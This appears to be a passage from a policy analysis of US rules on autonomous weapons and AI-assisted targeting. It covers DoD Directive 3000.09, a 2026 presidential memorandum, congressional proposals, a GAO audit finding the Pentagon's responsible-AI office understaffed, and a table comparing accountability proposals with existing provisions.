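Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, though Human Rights Watch (2023) says the revision did not change it radically. Its best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The phrase sets no minimum. The requirement also applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if the people using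 it exercise very little judgement in a particular strike.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has never required a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. Instead, an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials before development or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for these decisions and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Senior officials therefore answer for approving the weapon, not for approving a target. The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

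The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December no new version seems to have become public, although the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it.

Under the memorandum's section on accountability, commanders remain "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. The obligations it refers to concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. Nothing in the section makes a commander answer for checking what is in a building before a strike.

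Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office responsible for ensuring it. This is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum orders the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to write a joint strategy for it, in coordination with three other departments. But with six senior officials involved, each could expect another to take the lead. Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum directs no funding to the work, which is harder to answer.

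Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations. If the Pentagon responds with a new rule, the directive could cover decision-support systems for the first time, though he asked about American troops, not civilians. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could not drop the principle by rewriting its own policy. But this authority may not ensure careful review, since B. had authority over his targets and spent 20 seconds on each.

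### The office with three people

The Pentagon has an office for responsible AI, but it is short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The finding comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by the same month, or 126 for each person in the office.

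The office helps write the guidance and build the evaluation tools that other parts of the Pentagon are supposed to use. It doesn't review strikes, so filling the other seven positions would not have added a reviewer for any target. The audit also found 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). About 55 per cent were complete, against a target of 76 per cent for the previous fiscal year. The department counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether its AI had become more responsible as a result.

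The council where officials were supposed to resolve such problems had gone months without meeting. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the members' roles and how often they meet, in effect making specific officials responsible for the work.

American rules adopt some of the proposals above in part and apparently do not adopt others at all. The table compares the proposals with the directive, the June memorandum and the targeting doctrine behind the warehouse case.

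| Proposal | Closest public provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest people in the decision | A commander approves the target | Any limit on how many others sign |
| Named owner for each check | Particular staff estimate civilian harm and give legal advice | A clear owner for the building's current use if nobody requests vetting |
| Judgement recorded first | None apparent | Everything |
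| Written reasons | The target folder contains intelligence and legal notes | Why a reviewer accepted the machine's recommendation |
| Separate sources | Intelligence agencies can vet a target | Vetting is optional and may use the same database |
| Decision-responsibility prompts | None apparent | Everything |

The European Union's AI Act has a stricter rule, though the Act does not apply to military systems. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This requirement conflicts with Cummings's preference for fewer people.
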